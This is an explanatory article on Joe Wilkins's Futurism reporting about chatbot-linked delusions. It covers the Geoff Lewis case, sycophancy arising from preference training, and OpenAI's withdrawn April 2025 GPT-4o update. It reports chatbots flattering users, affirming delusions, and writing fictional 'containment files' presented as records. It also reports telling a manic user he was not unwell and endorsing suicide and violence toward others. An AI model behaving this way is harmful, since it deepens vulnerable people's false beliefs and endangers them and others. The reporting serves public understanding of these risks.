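# Joe Wilkins's Futurism reporting on chatbots, delusions and mental health

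## Wilkins, Futurism and the first reports of chatbot delusions

Joe Wilkins is a correspondent for Futurism, a science and technology news site. In the summer of 2025 he wrote several articles about people who appeared to lose touch with reality while using chatbots, especially OpenAI's ChatGPT. He reported first on Geoff Lewis, an OpenAI investor whose social media posts alarmed his peers, then on the technology industry's response, and later on a warning from psychiatric researchers. Other journalists had already been publishing similar accounts for about ten weeks when he began, several of them at Futurism.

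In the profile line beneath his article on Lewis, *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis* (2025), Wilkins calls himself a "tech and transit correspondent" and lists his subjects as transportation, infrastructure, and the role of new technologies in governance, surveillance and labor. A newer version has "tech and labor" instead and omits transportation. Neither version lists mental health. On his Futurism author page, he describes his focus as "the intersection of technology and power" and includes the Lewis story among his notable works, beside one on Uber drivers locked out of their app and another on pandemic loans that failed to reach workers. He earlier wrote about music and politics for outlets including Jacobin. In his chatbot articles, he likewise writes more about what companies owe their users than about diagnosis.

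### What the terms mean

*Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, an explainer from the University of Colorado's medical campus, defines psychosis as difficulty telling what is real from what is not (Hastings, 2025). Symptoms of psychosis can include hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there), disorganised thought, and delusions. A delusion is a fixed false belief, meaning one that the person keeps despite clear evidence against it. Chatbots give many people wrong answers, but someone who believes one and drops it when corrected does not have a delusion. Engineers also use "hallucination" for a chatbot's fluent falsehoods, a meaning unrelated to the psychiatric symptom.

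"AI psychosis" is press and clinical shorthand for delusions or psychosis that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a formal diagnosis, as *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes. Reddit users were using the term "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" by the spring of 2025, Futurism had used "ChatGPT psychosis" in a headline by June, and the broader "AI psychosis" became the usual term in August. Psychologists still use it with some care, and the American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) keeps it in quotation marks.

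The shorthand can suggest that the chatbot is the cause, though many clinicians who use it do not claim this. Keith Sakata, a research psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote in August 2025 that he had seen a dozen people hospitalised after losing touch with reality "because of AI". Harrison Dupré's *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* reported that he also cautioned that a link is not a cause, and that chatbot use tends to be one factor among several, alongside lost sleep, drugs and episodes of mood disorder. In a social media thread, Sakata offered a clinician's hypothesis about how chatbots might contribute. The brain predicts reality, checks the prediction, then updates its beliefs, and in psychosis the update fails. A chatbot that affirms whatever its user believes would interfere with that update.

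### How training on approval produces agreement

The technical name for this kind of affirmation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It can result from the way developers ordinarily build these products, without anyone deliberately designing it.

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models, programs that developers first train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. This stage already inclines the model to go along with its user. If someone writes like a prophet, more prophecy is a likely continuation, and training at this stage does not reward checking the facts.

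The second stage draws on human judgment. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which they prefer. From a large number of such choices they train a second program, the reward model, to give every reply a score r. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that a bigger gap in score stands for a more lopsided preference. The developers then adjust the chatbot until its replies earn higher scores, usually with a penalty that stops it from drifting too far from the original model.

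Chatbots learn flattery from the choices people make when comparing replies. These raters want accuracy and clarity, but they also tend to like agreement. Suppose that when two replies are otherwise equally good, they pick the one that agrees with the user 55 times out of 100. The formula turns that slight preference into a score advantage of about 0.2 for agreement. The adjustment then pushes all of the chatbot's replies toward agreement, including its replies to people whose beliefs are false or dangerous. With enough adjustment, the chatbot can end up agreeing with users almost every time.

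In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, in all five of the AI assistants they tested. In the human preference data they analysed, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

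Two other things can strengthen the effect. The first is that each reply becomes part of the text the model continues, so once a conversation has drifted into conspiracy theories, more of them become likely. The second is that companies measure engagement, meaning how much and how long people use a product, and often try to raise it. "The incentive is to keep you online," the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan told Futurism, a remark that The Week's *ChatGPT psychosis* repeated. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *AI and Mental Health Care*, described chatbots as designed to be "endlessly agreeable," often putting user retention ahead of therapeutic rigor.

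Approval and engagement are different, though. A company could train a chatbot on ratings alone, without looking at time spent, and still make it sycophantic.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI provided an unusually public example, which it explained in posts on April 29 and May 2, 2025. On April 25 the company had released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI later judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

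OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good, and none of its pre-release checks specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Users noticed the sycophancy within days. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and called it "overly flattering or agreeable". In the second post, it acknowledged that the model had also been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

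The update is good evidence that training on users' approval can produce sycophancy in a widely used product. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's users at about a tenth of the world's population. The update is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motive. In the Lewis story, Wilkins treated it as revealing a "goal" of keeping users engrossed, whereas OpenAI described a badly weighted training signal. The two accounts are compatible, since a company that wants people to return has a reason to collect thumbs-up ratings, but the update alone does not prove Wilkins's claim.

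The update also cannot explain most of the breakdowns journalists were starting to describe. It was in use for only a few days, and some of the cases were already months old.

### The reports before July 2025

Miles Klee wrote the first widely read report, published in Rolling Stone on May 4, 2025. He had followed up a Reddit discussion in which people described what had happened to partners and relatives. Futurism's senior editor Victor Tangermann summarised the article soon afterwards in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*. Tangermann described one of Klee's interviewees, a 41-year-old woman whose marriage had ended after her husband became absorbed in conspiratorial exchanges with ChatGPT. Her husband wept as he read her the messages, which called him a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker". When the couple met at a courthouse early in 2025 for their divorce, he told her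 about a conspiracy involving soap on food and said he believed someone was watching him. Another person's partner claimed to have received blueprints for a teleporter, and one man said his wife was remaking her life as a spiritual adviser because of the chatbot's messages.

Most of these accounts came from relatives. An exception was a man with a history of mental illness who had started using ChatGPT for coding. The conversation turned mystical, and he ended up asking whether it was real or he was delusional. Tangermann also quoted a Reddit user with schizophrenia, stable on medication, who worried that during a relapse ChatGPT "would still continue to affirm me".

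Tangermann's framing went beyond this material. He wrote that OpenAI's technology "may be driving countless of its users" into psychosis, but nobody had a count, and a few lines later he described the chatbot as mirroring and worsening problems that people already had. Nate Sharadin, a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had made much the same point to Rolling Stone, saying that people with existing tendencies now had an always-available partner to share their delusions with.

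Futurism's own investigation began in June and was mainly the work of Maggie Harrison Dupré, a senior staff writer. Her first piece, *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions*, described intense delusions that often had disastrous effects on people's lives. Noor Al-Sibai followed with *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds*, about users whose fixation on the chatbot had worsened an existing illness and led them to stop treatment. Futurism's *ai psychosis* index gives bylines and summaries for its articles. Also in June, The New York Times published an investigation by Kashmir Hill that reported on a death.

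Harrison Dupré's second article, at the end of June, was about people who had ended up in psychiatric hospitals against their will, or in jail. Slashdot quoted part of it on June 28 in *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'*. One man, after what she called a "ten-day descent into AI-fueled delusion", told his wife that he was very scared and needed to go to the hospital. Harrison Dupré had spoken to spouses, friends, children and parents, who described broken marriages, lost jobs and homelessness. Besides these accounts, she cited a San Francisco psychiatrist who had seen similar cases in his own practice.

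By August, Futurism had investigated dozens of cases, according to Harrison Dupré. These cases establish that such breakdowns happened and that some were severe, but they are little evidence of how common they were. The site found its cases partly by inviting readers to write in, and people whose chatbot use had done them no harm had no reason to respond. Interviews also couldn't settle whether a given person would have become ill anyway. In a later overview of the same reports, Time wrote more cautiously that long chatbot use "may trigger or amplify" psychotic symptoms in some people. ChatGPT's predominance in the stories should also be interpreted cautiously, since it was the most widely used chatbot.

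### Wilkins's articles, and those of his colleagues

Harrison Dupré continued to cover the subject. The bylines in Futurism's *Psychosis* index list her as the author of an article on Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself, and another on manipulative design in chatbots. In 2026 she covered an analysis of delusional users' chat records in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, and that October she reported on new research in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users*. Al-Sibai's *Psychiatrists Warn That Talking to AI Is Leading to Severe Mental Health Issues* is easy to mistake for Wilkins's work because Wilkins covered different research under a similar headline. Al-Sibai reported on an analysis by the Duke psychiatry professor Allen Frances and the Johns Hopkins student Luciana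 Ramos.

Wilkins wrote at least five articles on chatbots and users' mental health or false beliefs. He relied mostly on public posts or other people's research and testing, whereas Harrison Dupré had interviewed users' families. The Lewis story draws on her earlier interviews, and Futurism credits her with contributing reporting to it.

- In mid-July 2025 he published the Lewis story, about the investor's posts and the concern they caused.
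- On July 23, 2025 came *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*, for which Wilkins collected the responses of engineers, founders and researchers.
- *Psychiatric Researchers Warn of Grim Psychological Risks for AI Users*, from later that summer, is his account of a paper by 12 researchers that had not yet been through peer review.
- In *AI Therapist Goes Haywire, Urges User to Go on Killing Spree*, which he also wrote after the Lewis story, Wilkins described tests by the video journalist Caelan Conrad, who posed as a suicidal user for an hour each with a Replika companion and a self-described therapist on Character.ai. Both chatbots endorsed the wish to die, and the second went on to encourage violence against other people.
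- On September 30, 2026 he returned to the theme of validation with *People Who Drink Their Own Pee Are Obsessed With AI*, on members of Facebook groups who were using chatbots to confirm their belief that urine cures disease.

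## The Geoff Lewis story, July 2025

Geoff Lewis founded the venture capital firm Bedrock in 2018, after several years as a partner at Founders Fund. Bedrock's profile *Geoff Lewis* puts the firm's assets at more than $2 billion in 2025 and lists OpenAI among its core investments. Lewis had said that Bedrock joined every OpenAI financing round from spring 2021 onward. In November 2024, he wrote that a new purchase had made OpenAI the largest position across the firm's third and fourth main funds. Bedrock has not disclosed the size of the stake, but Wilkins estimated that the two funds totaled hundreds of millions of dollars.

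### The posts and the first responses

On July 15, 2025, Lewis posted a video on X about a "non-governmental system" that he said had targeted him over the past eight years. He said it "inverts signal until the person carrying it looks unstable." He blamed it for ordinary business setbacks, such as unanswered emails and contacts who paused their diligence (the checks that come before an investment) and never followed up. He also said that a single person had created the system, and that it had since "negatively impacted over 7,000 lives" and "extinguished 12 lives". In the passages Wilkins quoted, Lewis names neither that person nor any of the dead, and his only support for the deaths is his assertion that he had "fully pattern-traced" each one.

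Two days later, according to Know Your Meme's *Geoff Lewis SCP Foundation Cyberpsychosis*, Lewis posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies to him. "Over years, I mapped the Non-Governmental System," he wrote above them. "Over months, GPT independently recognized and sealed the pattern." The video drew more than 3 million views in a week, and the screenshots more than 4 million in five days. Futurism published Wilkins's article on July 18.

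Wilkins quoted four people from the technology industry. Jason Calacanis, who hosts the podcast This Week in Startups with Alex Wilhelm, said he couldn't tell whether Lewis was doing performance art or "going through an episode", and that someone needed to get him help. Wilhelm said there was "zero shame in getting help" and hoped the people around Lewis would step in if this was not a performance. Max Spero, an AI entrepreneur, called Lewis's case "the first time AI-induced psychosis has affected" someone so accomplished. Austen Allred, the founder of an AI training program for engineers, warned Lewis directly that models like ChatGPT tend to "find connections to things that are not real".

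These remarks support the headline's "His Peers Say" by showing that people in Lewis's industry were worried. They are poor evidence of what was wrong, because none of the four spoke as a clinician and Wilkins did not report that any of them had talked to Lewis. A picture caption mentions concern from "friends in the industry", but the article does not describe any of the people it quotes as Lewis's friend.

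### The resemblance to SCP Foundation fiction

Wilkins left out the second half of Spero's post, in which Spero wrote that ChatGPT had started producing "SCP-style roleplay" and that its memory feature, which carries details from one conversation into later ones, seemed to be keeping the roleplay going. Wilkins did report the theory of other social media users who had noticed the same resemblance to SCP.

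The SCP Foundation is a collaborative online horror project dating from 2007 and 2008. Its contributors write about a fictional secret organisation that captures paranormal objects and beings and hides them from the public. Most entries are mock confidential reports. A typical one gives the object a number and a containment class, sets out "Special Containment Procedures", and describes it in flat scientific prose, with black bars over the supposedly secret parts. The site now has more than 10,000 of these files.

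In his best-known prompt, Lewis asked ChatGPT to "return the logged containment entry" on a "non-institutional semantic actor", "confirm sealed classification" and "exclude interpretive pathology". Both the prompt and the reply closely match the conventions of the fiction.

| Convention in SCP files | Lewis's prompt | ChatGPT's replies |
|---|---|---|
| A catalogue number | Asks for a "logged" entry | "Entry ID: #RZ-43.112-KAPPA" |
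| Restricted access and redaction | "Confirm sealed classification" | An access level hidden behind black bars |
| Instructions for containment | "Containment entry" | Suggested "containment measures" |
| A strange entity in bureaucratic language | "Non-institutional semantic actor" | "Unbound linguistic process; non-physical entity" |

A language model can produce such a file without anyone asking it for fiction. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The wording of a prompt is therefore evidence of what kind of document the model is continuing. If factual prose were 1,000 times more common in the training text than containment-file fiction, but phrases like Lewis's were 100,000 times more frequent in the fiction, the odds after such a prompt would favor fiction by 100 to 1. The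 model does not do this calculation, but training it to predict the next token pushes its output in the same direction. Once the reply opens with an entry number, the next line is likely to be an access level.

People often use this ability deliberately. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT to answer as a British nobleman. That user knows the nobleman is invented, but nothing in the prompt Lewis posted marks the request as a game, and the reply is written as a record that already existed. The file was also about Lewis. In another screenshot, which Know Your Meme transcribed, ChatGPT stated that he had set off "a sealed internal containment event" through GPT-4o and that the system had named him "Mirrorthread".

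Lewis ended the prompt by telling ChatGPT to "exclude interpretive pathology", which appears to mean leaving out any suggestion that the ideas were a symptom of illness. If so, he had ruled out one of the few replies that might have helped him.

ChatGPT's replies resemble SCP fiction so closely that imitation is the likeliest explanation for their form. Other online horror stories and puzzle games use the same mock-official style, however, so the resemblance doesn't show which texts the model drew on. Nor does imitation explain why Lewis took the output as fact. Wilkins also suggested, as part of "one theory", that ChatGPT might be parroting SCP fiction "in a way that has led him to a dark place", but the similarity in style is not evidence of how the replies affected Lewis.

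### How little prompting ChatGPT needed

Later in July, Tangermann's *It Doesn't Take Much Conversation* looked at how easily other people could get the same kind of reply. Its main example came from an X user called David RSD, who had shared logs of his own conversations.

David RSD asked ChatGPT what the designation RZ-43.112-KAPPA referred to. ChatGPT replied that no publicly known archive or classification had that name and suggested, among other possibilities, that it might have come from an internet hoax or "creepypasta", meaning horror fiction copied around the web. He then pasted in several of Lewis's posts and one of Lewis's prompts. Within a few exchanges, ChatGPT produced its own file, with a "Threat Origin" and a "Model Integrity Safeguard Act" that Tangermann presumed did not exist. When David RSD asked skeptical questions, ChatGPT described the file as "a generated hypothetical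 reconstruction" and compared it to worldbuilding.

The first of these exchanges serves as a rough control. The model produced the fiction in response to Lewis's wording but not to the code name alone, which fits the explanation based on style. The last exchange suggests that the model could identify the file as invented, but did so only when a user pressed it.

Futurism also ran its own test. Tangermann wrote that the staff "didn't have much trouble" getting similar containment logs, and quoted one that described Mirrorthread as a "semi-autonomous linguistic construct". He did not give the prompts, the number of attempts or the model version, or say whether memory and web search were on. Search could matter because Lewis's posts had spread widely online by then, and ChatGPT might have found them. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT would readily write this material in July 2025, but it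 doesn't show how often ChatGPT would do so for someone who didn't use Lewis's phrases, or how Lewis himself came to receive it.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) later described a more controlled test of this kind. Researchers wrote 30 messages, one for each day, from an imaginary user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and whose odd experiences grow into psychotic ideas. A clinical psychologist on the team validated the script. The team then sent the same messages in the same order to fifteen models from four companies, which made it possible to compare the models, as Futurism's test did not. But the imaginary user never reacts to a reply, so the script cannot reproduce a conversation in which each side builds on the other.

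Tangermann thought that mutual escalation was the real danger. He cited psychiatrists' comparison with folie à deux, a rare disorder in which two people encourage each other's delusions, and argued that someone in the grip of a delusion would be unlikely to ask David RSD's skeptical questions. Lewis did come close in a screenshot that Tangermann quoted, asking whether "any semantic instability or pathology" had turned up in the actor's output. But he asked in the language of the file, and ChatGPT answered in the same language, with an account of "tiered interpretive diagnostics" performed on Mirrorthread. If he had asked more plainly, he might have got a plainer answer, as David RSD did.

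### From shared vocabulary to a shared cause

Wilkins connected Lewis to Futurism's earlier cases mainly by the language Lewis used. Families had told the site about relatives who passed around confusing AI-generated messages about conspiracies, scientific breakthroughs or mystical secrets. Wilkins found Lewis's talk of "recursion," "mirrors" and "signals" "strikingly similar," and Lewis was also posting ChatGPT's replies. Wilkins concluded that Lewis might be having the same kind of crisis.

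The shared vocabulary is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT had shaped how Lewis wrote. The screenshots are better evidence, since they show the chatbot supplying some of the terms. Neither proves that he was ill or that ChatGPT had made him ill. People who spend long enough with the same chatbot may pick up the same phrases whatever their state of mind, and Futurism's staff got a page of them just by testing it. The words also have more than one possible origin. Wilkins associated "recursion" with other troubled ChatGPT users, while Know Your Meme traced it to SCP stories.

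Wilkins drew on public material: the video, the posts and screenshots, Lewis's earlier statements about his investments, and remarks by Lewis's peers. He also used Futurism's previous interviews with families and psychiatrists. One of the psychiatrists, Joseph Pierre of the University of California, had told the site that people trust chatbots more than they arguably would a human being. Pierre was speaking generally, and Wilkins quoted no clinician about Lewis.

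Lewis did not answer Futurism's request for comment. Wilkins also didn't have the full chat logs, so he could not see what came before the screenshots Lewis chose to publish. He had no medical information, and no account from anyone who knew how Lewis had been sleeping, what stresses he was under, or how he had seemed before he used ChatGPT heavily. Press reports on the subject often have these gaps. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a study that tested chatbots with simulated delusional users, warned that such cases are not clinically validated, and that causation is hard to infer even when patients who use chatbots heavily turn up in clinics.

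Lewis's own chronology is the most useful evidence about what caused his beliefs, and Wilkins quoted it without discussing what it implies. Lewis said the system had been acting on him for eight years, or since about 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If his dates are right, the chatbot cannot have given him the original idea. It could still have amplified it by supplying a name, a case file and apparent outside confirmation. A man who has privately suspected something for years may become much surer of it, and much readier to announce it, once a chatbot he trusts presents the suspicion to him as an official record.

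ChatGPT's confirmation was weaker than Lewis believed. His prompt had already asserted that an entry existed and asked ChatGPT to confirm its classification, yet he wrote that GPT had recognised the pattern "independently".

Lewis's dates may also be unreliable, since people often revise their memory of when a conviction began, and he may have reinterpreted old setbacks after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Still, his account does not fit well with the pattern Wilkins described, of people who "were doing fine until they started spiraling" into chatbot use. On the public evidence, amplification is the more plausible of the two roles for ChatGPT, though that evidence cannot establish that it played even this role. The Daily Dot's *I’ve never seen a mental illness accelerate so rapidly*, which covered Lewis the same week, also called causation unclear and raised the possibility that chatbots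 speed up or deepen problems that people already have.

### OpenAI's reply and the charge about engagement

When Wilkins asked OpenAI about Lewis, the company referred him to a statement it had given Futurism for earlier stories. In it, OpenAI said it was "seeing more signs that people are forming connections or bonds with ChatGPT" and had to "approach these interactions with care". OpenAI had also told Futurism that it had hired a clinical psychiatrist with a forensic background and was developing ways to measure how ChatGPT affects people emotionally.

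OpenAI's statement did not address Lewis. A company has good reason not to discuss one user's mental health with a reporter, but OpenAI also avoided saying whether ChatGPT should have written those files for anybody. Tangermann complained that OpenAI was sending the same boilerplate to one publication after another. In the version he quoted, OpenAI wrote of reducing the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". The word "existing" implies that the trouble began with the user. Lewis's dates suggest roughly the same about his own case, though this is also the more comfortable reading for OpenAI.

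Wilkins saw a conflict of interest behind OpenAI's caution. "At the core of OpenAI's dilemma," he wrote, "is the question of engagement versus care for users' wellbeing." He argued that the company had designed ChatGPT to keep people engrossed, and cited the sycophantic update it had withdrawn that spring.

The Lewis material adds little to this charge. It contains no figures on how long he spent with ChatGPT, and nothing to suggest that OpenAI weighed his safety against his usage. The screenshots show ChatGPT going along with Lewis when a correction would have served him better. A commercial wish to hold his attention could explain that, but so could ordinary training and the style of his prompts. Wilkins had better support for his point about the embarrassment to OpenAI, because Lewis had a large financial interest in the company's success and nobody could easily dismiss him as a stranger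 to the technology.

### Writing about a named person's mental health

Lewis had made himself a subject for reporters by publishing the video under his own name, asking people to take it seriously, and alleging a dozen deaths. He managed other people's money, so his judgment mattered to more than his friends and family. His peers were already discussing his health on a popular podcast. A reporter who left out ChatGPT would have omitted something that Lewis himself put at the center of the story. Press accounts have also been unusually important on this subject. As late as August 2026, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) described understanding of AI-associated psychosis as resting largely on media reports and individual case reports.

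The case against the article is that nobody quoted in it was in a position to know Lewis's condition. The American Psychiatric Association's "Goldwater rule" bars its members from giving a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. The rule does not bind journalists, but the reason for it applies to them too. Public behavior is a poor guide to a person's condition, and a published guess can follow someone for life. A person in a crisis is also badly placed to answer questions from the press, so Wilkins could infer nothing from Lewis's silence. Lewis had also said in the video that the system makes people wonder "if the problem is just you", so an article raising that question risked looking to him like proof.

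The label is also a problem. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the term lumps together conditions that psychiatrists usually keep apart, and that it risks treating fairly mundane beliefs and behavior as illness. Lewis's claim about 12 deaths was hardly mundane, but Spero's phrase "AI-induced psychosis" named both a condition and a cause based on some posts.

Wilkins himself was more careful. He called it "a very delicate thing" to judge a public figure's mental health from afar, allowed that the posts might be performance art, and wrote only that Lewis "may be suffering some type of crisis". He hoped Lewis would get help and ended with a crisis line number. The headline, which said Lewis appeared to be suffering a "ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis", is harder to defend. It attributed this to his peers, but of those quoted, only Spero had said outright that AI was the cause.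 Futurism was justified in reporting the posts and the alarm they caused, but it could have used a headline that described the posts and left out Lewis's condition.

Lewis rejected that reading of his posts. "The video wasn't a collapse," he wrote on X. "It was clarity — outside the bounds of permission." He added that the system was real and that he had "receipts". Wilkins's article does not quote this denial. In another post, which The Daily Dot reproduced, Lewis said he had no current plans to release the receipts. Later that month, Tangermann noted that Lewis had stopped posting.

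Lewis remained head of Bedrock. Bedrock (2025) quoted him as founder and managing partner on September 18, when it announced that it had hired Michael Liftik, a former US Securities and Exchange Commission official, as its chief legal and governance officer. Bedrock's *After Performance* (2025), a memo to the market published under the firm's name that October, does not mention the July posts. F4 Fund's investor directory entry, *Bedrock*, still listed him in the same role in September 2026. Lewis does not appear to have explained the posts publicly, and his continued work at Bedrock is no evidence either way about his health in July 2025.

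## The industry's reaction and the question of company responsibility

On July 23, 2025, five days after the Lewis story, Wilkins published a second article about how people in technology were reacting. He wrote that the industry and its investors had said little about chatbot delusions until one of their own appeared to have them, and that Lewis's posts had prompted "an unprecedented outpouring of concern among high-profile individuals".

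Wilkins's material supports a smaller claim, since he quoted eight people, mostly software engineers, and identified none of them as working at OpenAI or leading a large AI company. Some people in the field had also spoken up earlier. In June, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, told The New York Times that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user". Longreads (2025) highlighted the remark that month.

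### Who spoke, and what they claimed

Several of the eight were mainly concerned about Lewis. Hish Bouabdallah, an engineer who had worked at Apple and Twitter, asked Lewis's friends and family to check on him. Jordan Burgess, an AI startup founder, told Lewis that ChatGPT would "write semi-coherent gibberish if you ask it to" and urged him to step away and spend more time with people. Travis Fischer, another engineer, joked about it.

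Cyril Zakka and Jeremy Howard tried to explain what had happened but disagreed about where the trouble starts. Zakka, a medical doctor at the AI company Hugging Face who noted that he was not a psychiatrist, also compared it to folie à deux. He likened the chatbot to the less dominant person, who takes on the other's delusion, and added that this person's belief often fades once the two are apart. If he was right, separating the two would not cure the user, who had the delusion first.

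Howard, a digital fellow at Stanford, thought Lewis and ChatGPT had influenced each other. He put the SCP wiki at more than 30 million words, about 30 times the length of the Harry Potter series, and argued that Lewis had happened on phrases that led ChatGPT to imitate its style. The replies then "triggered Geoff in turn", he wrote, because the wiki's writers make their stories compelling. David RSD's test supports Howard's claim about style, but Howard was guessing about Lewis's reaction.

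Yudkowsky described Lewis as "eaten by ChatGPT". He accepted that Lewis was probably unusually susceptible for a fund manager, but thought the case counted slightly against the idea that this happened only to low-status people. His argument holds only if Lewis was ill and ChatGPT had contributed, and Yudkowsky had no way of knowing whether either was true.

Two engineers blamed OpenAI directly. Jackson Doherty of TipLink asked Sam Altman to "fix your model to stop driving people insane". Wilson Hobbs, the founding engineer at the tax startup Rivet, wrote that "people have taken their own lives due to ChatGPT", a sentence Futurism displayed under the headline.

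Neither Hobbs nor Wilkins named specific cases, though Wilkins's introduction lists homelessness, involuntary commitment, "violent death and suicide" among the results of chatbot delusions. The homelessness and commitments match Harrison Dupré's June reporting, which was mainly about ChatGPT. The most likely match for the violent death is Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old ChatGPT user with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Police shot him in April 2025 as he ran at them with a knife. Wikipedia classifies his death as a suicide and reports that he believed OpenAI had killed a conscious being he knew through the chatbot.

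As of that July, other suicides were harder to connect to ChatGPT. The first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, filed in October 2024, concerned Character.AI, and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, did not sue OpenAI until August 2025. Hobbs's phrase "due to" therefore went well beyond the public evidence. Several families have since made the same allegation in court but still have to prove it.

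### The argument about responsibility

Hobbs also wrote that many people needed falsehoods to be true "so they can raise more money". Wilkins made the connection to engagement himself. He argued that investors' enthusiasm for AI pushes companies to put engagement numbers ahead of users' wellbeing, and he noted the irony that Lewis was one of those investors. Taken with the Lewis story, his argument has four steps:

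1. Companies choose how their chatbots behave.
2. They choose with engagement in mind, because growing use attracts investment.
3. A chatbot that agrees with people keeps them coming back.
4. People prone to delusions or in crisis bear the cost.

Wilkins did not set it out this way, and his main evidence was the sycophantic update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) provided much better evidence four months later in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and some anonymously.

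The investigation leaves little doubt that OpenAI chose the design. For the April update, its engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. The winner was known internally as HH. OpenAI released it even though the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had tried it and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise.

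Engagement mattered in that decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the product, which some colleagues found controversial. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair reason to collect the figure, but the company can't tell from return rates alone whether people find the chatbot useful or can't stop using it.

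Four employees told the reporters that users in the test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. This is imperfect evidence that agreement raises engagement, because the candidate versions also differed in other ways, and OpenAI's most vocal users complained about the flattery as soon as HH was public. People may like a chatbot that is mildly on their side but dislike one that obviously flatters them.

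Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted GG among them. HH was in use for only a few days, but GG was the default both before and after it, so many more of the breakdowns reported that spring could have involved a sycophantic model.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. They found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have worsened those outcomes, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have used it more. According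 to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not adopt the idea until months later.

None of this shows that OpenAI expected its chatbot to make people delusional. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not search conversations for psychological distress. But some of its staff had seen that its models could harm users. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, had tested an earlier model on questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Miles Brundage, a former senior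 adviser at OpenAI, told The Wall Street Journal that AI companies were trading off work on sycophancy "against shipping new models".

Wilkins's argument has proved stronger than the evidence he gave for it in July 2025. OpenAI gave usage figures more weight than a specific warning about excessive validation. The employees' accounts suggest commercial pressure and poor testing, but they do not support the stronger charge that the company knowingly accepted psychosis among users for the sake of growth.

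### Earlier illness and the case of Jacob Irwin

The main objection to blaming the companies is that something else may have come first, such as illness, isolation, lost sleep or drugs. OpenAI's statements have tended to support this view. Altman wrote of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Keith Sakata, the San Francisco psychiatrist, called AI "the trigger" but "not the gun", in a thread that Futurism quoted. On suicide, Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argued that people have an almost desperate need for something to blame after such a death, and that the blame had moved from cyberbullying to social media and now to generative AI.

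The case of Jacob Irwin, which Futurism retold from a Wall Street Journal report, shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. Irwin, who was 30, had long used ChatGPT for IT problems, and in March 2025 he asked it about his amateur theory of faster-than-light travel. By May it was telling him the theory was correct. He ended up in hospital three times, once for 17 days, and lost his job. Doctors diagnosed a "severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms".

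Irwin raised his doubts with ChatGPT. When he said he hoped he wasn't crazy, it replied that crazy people don't stop to ask. When he told it that he was not eating or sleeping and asked whether he was unwell, it answered, "Not by any clinical standard." His questions were direct, but they did not get the straight answer that David RSD got.

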